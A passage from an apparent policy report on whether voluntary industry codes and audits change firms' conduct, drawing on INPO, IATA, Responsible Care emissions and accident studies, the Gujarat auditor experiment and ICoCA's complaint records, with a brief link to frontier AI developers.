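| Condition | US nuclear operators | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes: 26 utilities in 2010, 22 members in 2025 | No: 250 members in early 2007 |
| One accident harms every firm | Yes, before INPO, but utilities acted on it only after Three Mile Island | Partly, and long before the audit |
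| An insurer or partner wants the inspection | Mostly after INPO began: the utilities formed NEIL in 1980 | Yes: code-share partners already required audits |
| A regulator stands behind the code | Yes: the NRC could already close plants, and added a training rule in 1993 | Partly: the US regulator had accepted the audit, while other states made it law later |

The nuclear industry's small size helped INPO apply peer pressure, because all the chief executives could meet in one room and each knew who had the worst plant. IATA had ten times as many members and relied instead on outside auditors and a public list of the airlines that had passed. Its experience suggests that a large industry can also keep its members under a strict code. Having few firms does not guarantee success, which matters for frontier AI developers because they are also few.

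The fear of a shared disaster explains why utilities founded INPO better than it explains why they stayed. Chemical companies had the same fear after Bhopal, but SOCMA still took more than 200 of them out of Responsible Care. The fear is also weaker among airlines, because passengers can avoid an airline that has had a crash. Few people can choose which nuclear plant they live near, and the accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to close all its nuclear plants.

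Insurers and partners could directly affect a firm's income. NEIL could raise a utility's premiums every year, even if memories of Three Mile Island faded. An airline that lost a code-share partner also lost the passengers that partner sent it. Many airlines already faced this financial pressure before IATA set its deadlines, which probably helps explain why so few left. In the nuclear industry, the pressure developed alongside INPO, so it cannot explain why utilities founded the organisation, but it probably helped keep them in it.

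Regulators also supported both codes. The NRC could shut a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom, and it came to rely on INPO's accreditation of utilities' training programmes. Before IATA made the IOSA audit compulsory for its members, the US Federal Aviation Administration let American airlines use it to check their foreign partners, as FlightGlobal reported at the time. Chile announced in March 2006 that it would require IOSA for its airlines, and Egypt followed in May. By 2009 at least nine countries had written the audit into law. Most of this government support came after IATA's decision, so governments may have been following the industry as much as pushing it.

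Both codes had a powerful outsider that wanted the inspection, and both kept strict rules while helping weaker firms meet them. INPO sends more experts to its worst plants, and IATA gave airlines up to three years to meet its rules and paid for much of their preparation. Two industries are too few to measure how much each of these conditions mattered.

INPO also benefited at first from having members that hardly competed. Most utilities sold power in their own territories, so they could share embarrassing information without helping a rival. Some now compete, and companies with new reactor designs are protective of their technology. Place told Gallier that INPO was preparing nondisclosure agreements so that it could talk to some of these companies.

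### Is membership still voluntary?

No law requires a nuclear operator to belong to INPO. But the NRC requires operators to carry property insurance, and an operator that left INPO might lose that insurance. It would also need another way to satisfy the NRC's training rule. An existing operator that refuses INPO's inspections therefore risks its business.

Universal membership under these conditions is weak evidence that operators think the inspections are worth the money. It also makes the secrecy harder to justify. INPO's standards have some of the force of law, yet utility executives make up most of its board, and the public cannot find out how well a local plant meets them. The NRC still enforces the legal minimum in public, while INPO adds a second set of obligations with much less public scrutiny.

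Airlines have more choice than nuclear operators. An airline can fly without belonging to IATA, and one that leaves can rejoin after it passes the audit. In countries such as Egypt, however, the audit is compulsory even for an airline that resigns from IATA.

New reactor companies do not yet depend on INPO, and many have not joined its programme for reactor suppliers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy programme to test new reactors in April 2026 was a member. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, partly because the company did not know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of the newcomers have never operated a plant, so they have not seen inspections save them money.

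Some reactor developers may never need INPO the way existing utilities do. The Department of Energy authorises the test reactors, and Place said INPO had not settled on a role there. Companies that later seek a licence under the NRC's traditional rules will have to meet its training requirements, and their insurers may ask about INPO's standards. The decision is becoming urgent. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction between June and early November 2026.

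The regulator, the NRC, plans to cut its routine plant inspections by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's record and calls its reviews far more intrusive than the NRC's. But INPO spent more than two years warning Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom, and the utility replaced its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant. If the NRC finds fewer problems itself, INPO may more often have to persuade utilities without the NRC's help.

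## Do firms behave differently under signed codes and audited codes?

Before the chemical industry's Responsible Care program required certification, membership did not reduce plants' toxic pollution and may have increased it, but it probably prevented some serious accidents. After outside auditors began certifying members in 2005, researchers could not detect a further change in pollution or accidents. The earlier example of 100 firms assumed that firms ignore a code that nobody checks and comply with one that auditors enforce, and this evidence fits neither assumption well.

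Researchers can study Responsible Care closely because American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, whether or not they belong to a code. Researchers can use the resulting database, the Toxic Release Inventory, to compare members with other firms. No similar record exists of how security guards treat civilians, and fatal accidents at chemical plants are too rare to judge any one company by. Most of the evidence on conduct under voluntary codes therefore concerns emissions.

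### Pollution before the audits

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) was the first large statistical test of Responsible Care. It covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants. A board member of the association that ran the program called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to follow the code.

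King and Lenox first had to make different plants comparable. They weighted each chemical by how small a spill the EPA required companies to report. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, separately for each narrow branch of the industry and each year:

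predicted emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant counted as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted. By this measure, members improved more slowly than other firms. The difference in any one year was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

The association existed long before its code, so King and Lenox could also examine the same members' behavior before the code, from 1987 to 1989. After the code began, the yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could have cited a large improvement that had little to do with the code. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* credits participation in 2023 with lower emissions and fewer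 injuries, but such figures are weak evidence of the program's effect without a comparison to other firms.

King and Lenox suggest that membership might slow a company's improvement because it works like insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can argue that it was following accepted practice, and campaigners who cannot see inside its plants may focus elsewhere. A less damning explanation is that members had already made the cheap reductions. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

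#### Who belonged

Members were larger than other chemical firms, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognized it. Members also polluted more than similar firms and more often worked in heavily polluting branches of the industry, which looks like adverse selection.

But the association made the code a condition of membership, so many of the companies on the 1990 list had presumably joined earlier for lobbying and other services. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew about the code when they applied. They were also dirtier than non-members of the same type, though by a smaller margin than the 1990 members. The firms that left were dirtier than comparable non-members too, which suggests that clean companies were not leaving to avoid being associated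 with dirtier ones.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that some attracted leaders and others laggards, so such codes do not inevitably fill up with the worst performers. But the comparison cannot show whether sanctions would have attracted better firms, because with only four programmes, any difference in sanctions may coincide with differences in customers, regulation or the visibility of pollution.

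#### Separating conduct from membership

If dirty firms are more likely to join, a simple comparison may make the code look responsible for problems its members already had. King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms. When they did, the gap in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

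This method estimates the code's effect only from firms that joined or left during the study. If a company belonged throughout, the code's effect cannot be separated from the effects of the company's other permanent traits. Few firms joined or left, so the estimate was imprecise, and King and Lenox were more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found another weakness in King and Lenox's study. King and Lenox had employee counts for 1996 and estimated earlier ones partly from a production ratio that plants reported to the government. Plants reported this ratio inconsistently, so one whose output had fallen by 20% might write 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead compiled employee numbers from a commercial database, though the number of employees is still only a rough guide to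 a plant's output.

They also used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect the pollution being measured. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of what the code requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the code, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If many such plants pollute less than similar plants outside the code, the code is probably the reason.

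In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the model, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. In the results published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years, the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9%. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase would offset more than three years of that decline.

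The change from "no reduction" to 15.9% suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample and the model. The method would also fail if Dow's engineers took what they had learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, because the New Jersey clean-up would then directly affect Louisiana's pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked whether their instruments were consistent with one another, but this test can miss a flaw that all the instruments share. Still, two studies with different methods did not find that the unaudited code reduced pollution.

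### What certification added

King and Lenox suggested that a code might need "informed outsiders" to investigate its members and impose sanctions. The American Chemistry Council (ACC) then brought in outside auditors, which made part of this idea testable. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. The result held under several sets of assumptions.

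Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period:

effect = (members after − members before) − (others after − others before)

If members' plants were always dirtier, that difference cancels out, as does any trend that affects both groups equally. The method works only if the two groups' emissions would have followed parallel paths without certification. Vidovic and colleagues also used instrumental variables in case firms had chosen to belong for reasons related to their emissions.

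*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), an earlier draft, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It used a somewhat larger sample of 935 plants, all owned by multi-plant firms. Before certification, members' plants released on average about 96,000 pounds more toxic chemicals into the air each year than other plants. Afterwards the gap was only 38,000 pounds, so by this measure auditing looks very successful.

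But members' plants started with far higher emissions, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds. A few huge plants also dominate an average measured in pounds. When the draft used logarithms, which compare proportional changes, the apparent success disappeared. The typical member plant emitted about 14 times as much as the typical non-member plant before certification and about 15 times as much afterwards.

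#### How much the result rules out

A finding of no discernible effect does not rule out a modest one. With controls for other influences, the draft's main proportional estimate was a 5% increase in emissions, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 12% to an increase of about 26%. The estimate therefore cannot exclude a 10% cut, which would matter to people living near a plant.

The draft also found that certified plants compared better with other plants in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005, possibly because audits take several years to change a company's habits. But those were also the years around a deep recession, and the draft had no direct measure of plants' output. If members cut production more than other firms, their emissions would have fallen for reasons unrelated to the audits.

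The ACC's schedule may also hide part of the effect. Its board adopted certification in 2002, so companies had about three years to prepare before the period the study counts as "after". Any improvement they made in those years would count towards the "before" period and make the audits look less useful. The draft excluded plants that moved in or out of the code, so it measures how audits affected companies that stayed, not those that left to avoid being audited.

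Even a perfect study might have found that certification had little effect. Certification required a management system but did not require companies to reduce pollution to any particular level, so a company could pass with modest goals and good paperwork. By then the law also required most of what the code did, which left less for certification to add. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that mandatory audits mainly reduce wilful non-compliance. If most of the remaining pollution was legal and consistent with the code, auditors had little wilful non-compliance to correct.

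The evidence on ISO 14001, the model for the ACC's certification, is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, and one that found no such link. Most of these facilities had sought a certificate themselves or had customers who wanted one, whereas the ACC required every member to be certified at once. Certification may have more effect on companies that already intend to use it.

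### Accidents are a different story

The code that chemical companies wrote after Bhopal may have reduced accidents more clearly than emissions. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before certification was introduced. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants to others with similar observable characteristics, gave an estimate of 0.66.

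Those two figures are far apart, and the larger one needs some caution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other firms' plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. According to the main model, members' rate would have been 4.31 without the code, almost four times that of other firms. That is possible if members handled more dangerous processes, but it is a large gap to attribute to differences that the code supposedly concealed.

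The main model relies on the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms to reduce these pollutants, so a firm that emitted many of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust gases has little to do with preventing explosions or falls. But if managers overhauled safety while installing that equipment, the estimated effect of the code would wrongly include the resulting improvements. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

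The matching estimate avoids the assumption about air pollutants, but it cannot account for unrecorded differences between firms. It implies a reduction of about 29% relative to members' actual accident rate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value even this smaller benefit at $180 million a year, based on property damage of $26 million per accident. That value is probably too high, because almost a third of the accidents neither involved a chemical process failure nor were linked to a violation of safety rules that the code covered, and a serious accident such as a worker's fatal fall may destroy no property.

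As with pollution, certification had no significant further effect on the probability or severity of accidents, according to *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which covered 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. Accidents are so rare that this study, too, could have missed a modest change.

| | Membership before certification | Certification from 2005 |
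|---|---|---|
| Toxic pollution | No reduction found, and possibly an increase of up to 15.9% | No discernible further effect |
| Serious accidents | Estimated reduction of 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year | No significant further effect |

The unaudited code may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. An accident can raise a company's insurance premiums and expose it to lawsuits, while many of the toxic releases in the government's database were legal and cost the company nothing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that managers can often improve safety by paying more attention to it, whereas cutting pollution may require a new production process. Under Responsible Care, chief executives signed an annual report on their company's performance, and those from leading companies put pressure on laggards at regional meetings.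 That pressure might lead a busy executive to ask more questions about safety, but it would not be enough reason to rebuild a plant.

Nuclear operators had a similar incentive to listen to their industry's inspectors, since avoiding shutdowns saved them money. A code without audits seems most likely to change firms' behavior when the change would benefit them anyway but they have neglected to make it.

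### A security pledge with no auditor

Software makers have recently tried a broad code with very light commitments. In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies, and by early 2025 more than 250 had signed. Each company promised a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year of signing:

- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in
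- reduce the use of default passwords
- reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security updates
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of being sued
- publish prompt and accurate records of vulnerabilities
- make it easier for customers to find evidence of an intrusion

CISA's Secure by Design pledge is not legally binding. CISA asks signatories to document their progress publicly and encourages those that fall short to tell it what they tried and what got in the way. It does not certify the results, and a company that does nothing faces no penalty under the pledge. The first signatories reached the end of their one-year period in May 2025. Most of what is known about their progress comes from the companies' own reports, and each company could choose how to measure success. These reports can show that a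 company has removed default passwords from a product, but not whether it would have done so without the pledge or how it compares with companies that never signed.

Repeating King and Lenox's study for software would be difficult. Researchers could count the vulnerabilities in each company's products, but a company that keeps its promise to publish more complete records may appear to have more. They could instead count the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which CISA lists publicly. Attackers prefer widely used products, though, so researchers would have to adjust for how many customers each company has, much as King and Lenox adjusted for plant size.

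The chemical industry's experience is only partly encouraging. Some of the goals cost little and mostly need a manager's attention, as accident prevention often does. Removing a whole class of vulnerability, however, may require rewriting old software. Customers usually bear much of the loss when attackers exploit a flaw, so on this goal a software maker is more like a factory whose pollution harms its neighbours.

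### The case for breadth without enforcement

Supporters of broad codes would object that comparing members with non-members misses much of what the codes do. King and Lenox describe how a code could change conduct without formal sanctions, by embarrassing laggards in front of their peers, changing what managers regard as their job, or spreading useful methods.

Responsible Care's product stewardship rules required companies to take responsibility for chemicals after they left the factory, which many had not considered their business. Its more than 100 management practices gave companies with little expertise something to copy. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, and when members' own reports showed slow progress, it began to offer them help. If the association had started by expelling the slowest companies, it would have lost the chance to teach them.

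Some of these benefits may also have reached companies that never joined. The code required members to examine the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and to train them where necessary. It may also have led campaigners and regulators to expect more of non-members. If so, Responsible Care caused part of the non-members' faster improvement after 1990, which the studies treated as evidence against the code. King and Lenox acknowledge this possibility. But new federal air rules and other EPA programmes were also pushing companies to reduce pollution in the 1990s, and comparing members with non-members cannot show how much of the improvement came from the code.

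A broad code can also survive free riders. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough firms reduce their pollution to keep the programme credible, even though others do nothing. The firms that act do so because they would lose more than the others if the programme failed and the government imposed stricter rules. In the chemical industry, a company as large as DuPont might have had enough at stake to cut its pollution even if some competitors did not. The model depends on a believable threat of regulation, and the firms that do nothing still pollute as much as before.

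The evidence on learning gives less support to the idea that a broad code mainly helps the weakest firms. A study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard, cited by King and Lenox, found that Responsible Care had most influence where a company already had some environmental programme. Information also moved more easily among the more advanced companies. A weaker firm that signs a code may gain access to other members' knowledge but lack the staff to use it.

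An unaudited code can also weaken oversight by regulators. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall probability of an inspection did not fall, because inspectors also respond to accidents and complaints. But planned inspections are the ones that can find a problem before anyone is hurt. Regulators should know that a code has improved safety before they reduce planned inspections of the companies that signed it.

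Perhaps the best argument for starting with a broad membership is that a sponsor can add enforcement later. Companies that have signed a code have already publicly accepted its rules, so the sponsor only has to persuade them to let someone check their compliance. The private security code and Responsible Care both added enforcement this way, though many firms did not go along with it.

The chemical industry took 13 years to make certification mandatory, and members then had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. A sponsor that intends to tighten its code could avoid such a delay by announcing a date for the first audits when it invites firms to sign. Some firms would then refuse, but those that signed would know when audits would begin.

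## What do auditors, monitors and complaints bodies detect?

A code that loses members when it adds oversight gains little in return unless the oversight finds breaches. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited reported about a third as many pollution violations as independent checkers found. After researchers changed how auditors were hired and paid, the proportion rose to almost nine-tenths. ICoCA publishes figures on complaints and terminations in private security, but no independent checks like those in Gujarat to compare them with, so outsiders cannot tell how many breaches it misses.

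### An experiment with factory audits

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The formal rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

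The regulator, the auditors and the factories nevertheless all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently skipped measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

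- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

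Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The percentages below follow from the study's estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the recheck | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditor | 15.5% | 33.1% |
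| Violations the auditor reported for every 100 in the recheck | 35 | 86 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, the gap between audits and rechecks was too one-sided to come from chance changes in pollution between the two. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, old-system auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some auditors had probably invented a safe number without measuring anything.

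In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants researchers had assigned to them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

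Part of this result comes from a few plants that were extremely dirty under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution a good deal, but many still exceeded the legal limit, and the share of readings within it hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain which plants responded to honest audits. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A voluntary code can copy the audits, but it also needs a penalty that its members fear.

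Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had some effect of its own. The test also lasted only two years, and auditors and checkers might start colluding over a longer period.

The law required these audits, so plants could not escape them by leaving a code. Even so, about 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed that the rule did not apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding the audit.

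### Why an auditor chosen by the firm is lenient

An auditor who depends on a company for work risks losing it by reporting a violation, because the company can hire someone else next year. A reputation for easy reports also attracts new customers. Price competition favors dishonest auditors too, because an auditor who agrees on the result with the company in advance can save money by not measuring anything. Honest auditors therefore have to charge more for reports that companies don't like as much.

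Auditors also have some incentives to be strict. They can lose their licences, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, even in Gujarat. A company whose buyers distrust easily obtained certificates may well want a strict auditor. But most of the auditors' incentives in Gujarat evidently favoured leniency.

Changing only one of the four parts would probably have achieved little. With higher pay alone, an auditor could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the client. With rechecks alone, clients could still look for a lenient auditor. Random assignment alone fails if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

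#### Lenient audits and long membership lists

The earlier example had 100 firms with compliance costs of 1 to 100, an audit cost of 5, a membership benefit of 30, and auditors who caught every breach. Suppose instead that auditors catch only 35% of breaches, as under Gujarat's old system, and that a firm that is caught loses the whole benefit.

A firm that joins and breaks the rules can now expect to gain 0.65 × 30 − 5 = 14.5. A firm that complies gains 25 minus its compliance cost, so only firms with costs of 10 or less do better by complying. If auditors catch 86% of breaches, a firm that would break the rules can expect to lose 0.8 by joining, so it does not join.

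| Breaches that auditors catch | Firms that join | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100 | 10 |
| 86% | 25 | 25 |

The lenient audit keeps all 100 firms in the code, while the accurate audit drives away three-quarters of them but more than doubles the number that comply. A sponsor that introduces audits and loses no members should therefore check whether the auditors are reporting any violations. Full membership might not last under the lenient audit, because the benefit of belonging would fall once buyers learned that 90 of the 100 members were cheating.

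### Auditors in supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers against codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

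These are differences in what auditors reported, and nobody went back to the factories to count the violations they had missed. A returning team may find fewer violations because the factory has fixed the old ones, or because the team has become friendly with the manager. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also be better run. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence on payment because it avoids this problem by assigning plants to audit systems at random. The supply-chain study makes it more likely that the Gujarat result also holds in other countries and for other kinds of rules.

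A code could act on several of these findings without charging members much more. It could rotate auditors, train them better and include women on audit teams, since female workers may tell women things they don't tell men. It could also let buyers pay for inspections, as the 18 manufacturers did when they commissioned inspections of chemical distributors.

Auditors can be strict without being hostile. In a second paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied thousands of audits by one large auditing company and found that suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained and when the programme signalled a cooperative approach, and most when both were true. Suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure and their buyers were more sensitive to it.

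### Can a certificate show respect for human rights?

Auditors of private security companies mostly examine management systems, because they cannot repeat a guard's encounter with a villager the way an inspector can retest a factory's waste water. They look for a human rights policy, a risk assessment, training, and a way for outsiders to complain.

Sorcha MacLeod, a legal scholar, saw this process as a human rights expert for a certification body in the British government's trial of the PSC.1 standard. MacLeod (2015), in *Private Security Companies and Shared Responsibility*, points out that the company pays for the audit and chooses which operations the audit covers. A company with guards in Iraq could seek a certificate for a single project in a more peaceful country. Clients who don't ask about the scope may assume that the certificate covers Iraq too.

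Auditors in the trial also differed in their knowledge of human rights. Some certification bodies hired specialists, while others only trained their existing auditors. There was some concern that the specialists held companies to a higher standard, which gives a company that can choose its auditor a reason to avoid specialists. One auditor told MacLeod that some governments had refused to let auditors visit sites.

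#### The sixteen certified companies

From February to September 2018, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt checked the websites of the 16 companies then certified by ICoCA for information that the standards required them to publish (*Certifying Private Security Companies*, 2019). None met every human rights indicator, and one met none. Two had no accessible complaints procedure for outsiders. Seven offered a procedure but did not explain how it worked, and five had designed theirs mainly for employees. Some companies accepted complaints only in English, or only in writing to a head office in another country.

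Some companies had become worse since they were certified. Several had removed human rights policies they had published, and one link to a complaints procedure was broken for at least eight months. This counts against the hope that companies gradually absorb a standard after adopting it.

A website is limited evidence of how guards behave. A company can delete a policy by accident while its guards still follow it, and a company with an excellent website may employ violent guards. Some pages may also have disappeared after the auditor's last visit. But a missing page is about the easiest fault for an auditor to find. If auditors overlooked such faults or let them continue, clients have reason to doubt the checks they cannot see.

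MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt also object to the method itself. Companies normally use risk management to protect themselves, whereas under human rights standards they should consider the people they might harm. A beating that no journalist or lawyer hears about may seriously injure the victim but pose little risk to the company. In MacLeod's research, half of the uncertified companies omitted local communities when describing the outsiders affected by their work, so even a thorough risk assessment could miss harm to those communities.

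Outsiders can rarely check an auditor's judgment because certification bodies treat their methods as trade secrets and companies do not have to publish the results. In 2019 only three accredited bodies offered these audits, and in such a small market each was under pressure to keep its clients. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt still think certification can work, and they saw some improvement in how companies understood human rights. They want auditors to be better trained, audits to be more open, and ICoCA to be able to question a certificate.

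#### ICoCA's answer

ICoCA requires more than an outside certificate because its board compared the recognised standards with the code and concluded that they left gaps, although some governments and companies disagreed. A company seeking ICoCA certification must also submit its audit results, any plan for correcting faults, and information about how it assesses human rights risks. ICoCA says that its continuing monitoring and complaints procedure, with help from civil society groups, then show whether companies carry out their commitments.

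ICoCA's certification fills gaps in the standards, but it does not test whether the outside auditor did a good job. ICoCA's articles say that its certification must complement the outside certificate and not duplicate it. According to MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, ICoCA's stakeholders therefore discouraged it from looking into auditors' competence, and it took most certificates at face value.

ICoCA now has some control over who may audit, because certification bodies without specific accreditation for the security standards must meet ICoCA's own competency requirements. These requirements keep out unqualified auditors but do not stop qualified ones from being lenient. The growing number of accepted bodies also gives companies more auditors to choose from.

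ICoCA could go further with a recheck like the one in Gujarat, picking a few recent audits at random each year and sending its own staff to repeat part of the work. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt believe that ICoCA's mandate already allows it to re-examine audited operations where there is cause for concern, though it would have to expand its monitoring procedure. Random selection would be better, because a lenient audit is unlikely to give anyone cause for concern.

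### What ICoCA's monitoring and complaints have found

ICoCA's annual self-assessments help identify companies that have stopped cooperating. In 2021 ICoCA ended the membership or affiliation of three companies that had not submitted one.

Site visits can detect more, because a visitor can talk to guards and neighbours. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) mentions its first field-based review at North Mara, a gold mine that Barrick operates in Tanzania. But ICoCA's public summary of compliance has no count of visits and does not separate the problems monitors found from those complainants reported.

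The summary does include complaints, terminations and "compliance concerns", which seem to be possible breaches that ICoCA is following up. The table below combines ICoCA's figures for 2021, 2022 and part of 2026.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that year | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| – alleging a breach of the code | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| – against members | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Complaints since ICoCA began | 36 | 43 | 57 |
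| – alleging a breach of the code | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| – against members | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| Compliance concerns since ICoCA began | 14 | 16 | 39 |
| Terminations that year | 12 | 5 | 1 |

ICoCA's complaint figures are inconsistent. The 36 complaints up to 2021 and the five in 2022 make 41, not the reported 43. Adding the 14 from 2026 to 43 gives the reported total of 57, which leaves no complaints for 2023 to 2025. The number alleging a breach rose by 15 while the total rose by only 14. Two complaints alleged a breach in 2021, but the running total of such complaints for that year is zero. ICoCA may have reclassified old complaints or failed to update some totals, so small changes from year to year mean little.

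ICoCA has received few complaints, and only a third of them alleged a breach of the code. Twenty-three were against members, fewer than two a year for an association that has had roughly 100 to 190 companies. Most of the other 34 presumably concerned companies outside ICoCA, over which it has no authority, though some may have concerned affiliates. The summary also omits how many complaints ICoCA upheld.

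The terminations show more enforcement of procedure than of conduct. Of the 18 in these three years, three were for missing self-assessments and three for failing to cooperate in good faith. The summary gives no reason for the other 12, some of which may have been for unpaid dues. The companies that failed to cooperate could include one that refused to correct a real abuse. But ICoCA has no separate category for breaking the code's rules on conduct, and as of early 2019 it had never suspended a company for that.

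### Why people complain so rarely

The number of complaints depends on how many breaches occur and how often the people affected complain, so a low number does not show that breaches are rare. Ten complaints could result from ten breaches that were all reported, or from 1,000 breaches of which 1% were reported.

Good conduct probably explains part of the low number of complaints. Many guards work at a gate and seldom use force, and companies willing to join ICoCA may be better than average. Some people complain only to the company, and ICoCA's figures omit these cases whether the person got a fair result or gave up.

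The websites in MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt's study suggest that access is a serious problem. A farmer who speaks no English can do little with an English form, and may not know which company employs the guard or that an association in Geneva accepts complaints. The disputes in ICoCA's cases over unpaid wages and broken contracts fit this explanation, because a guard knows who his employer is and may have a contract to prove his claim.

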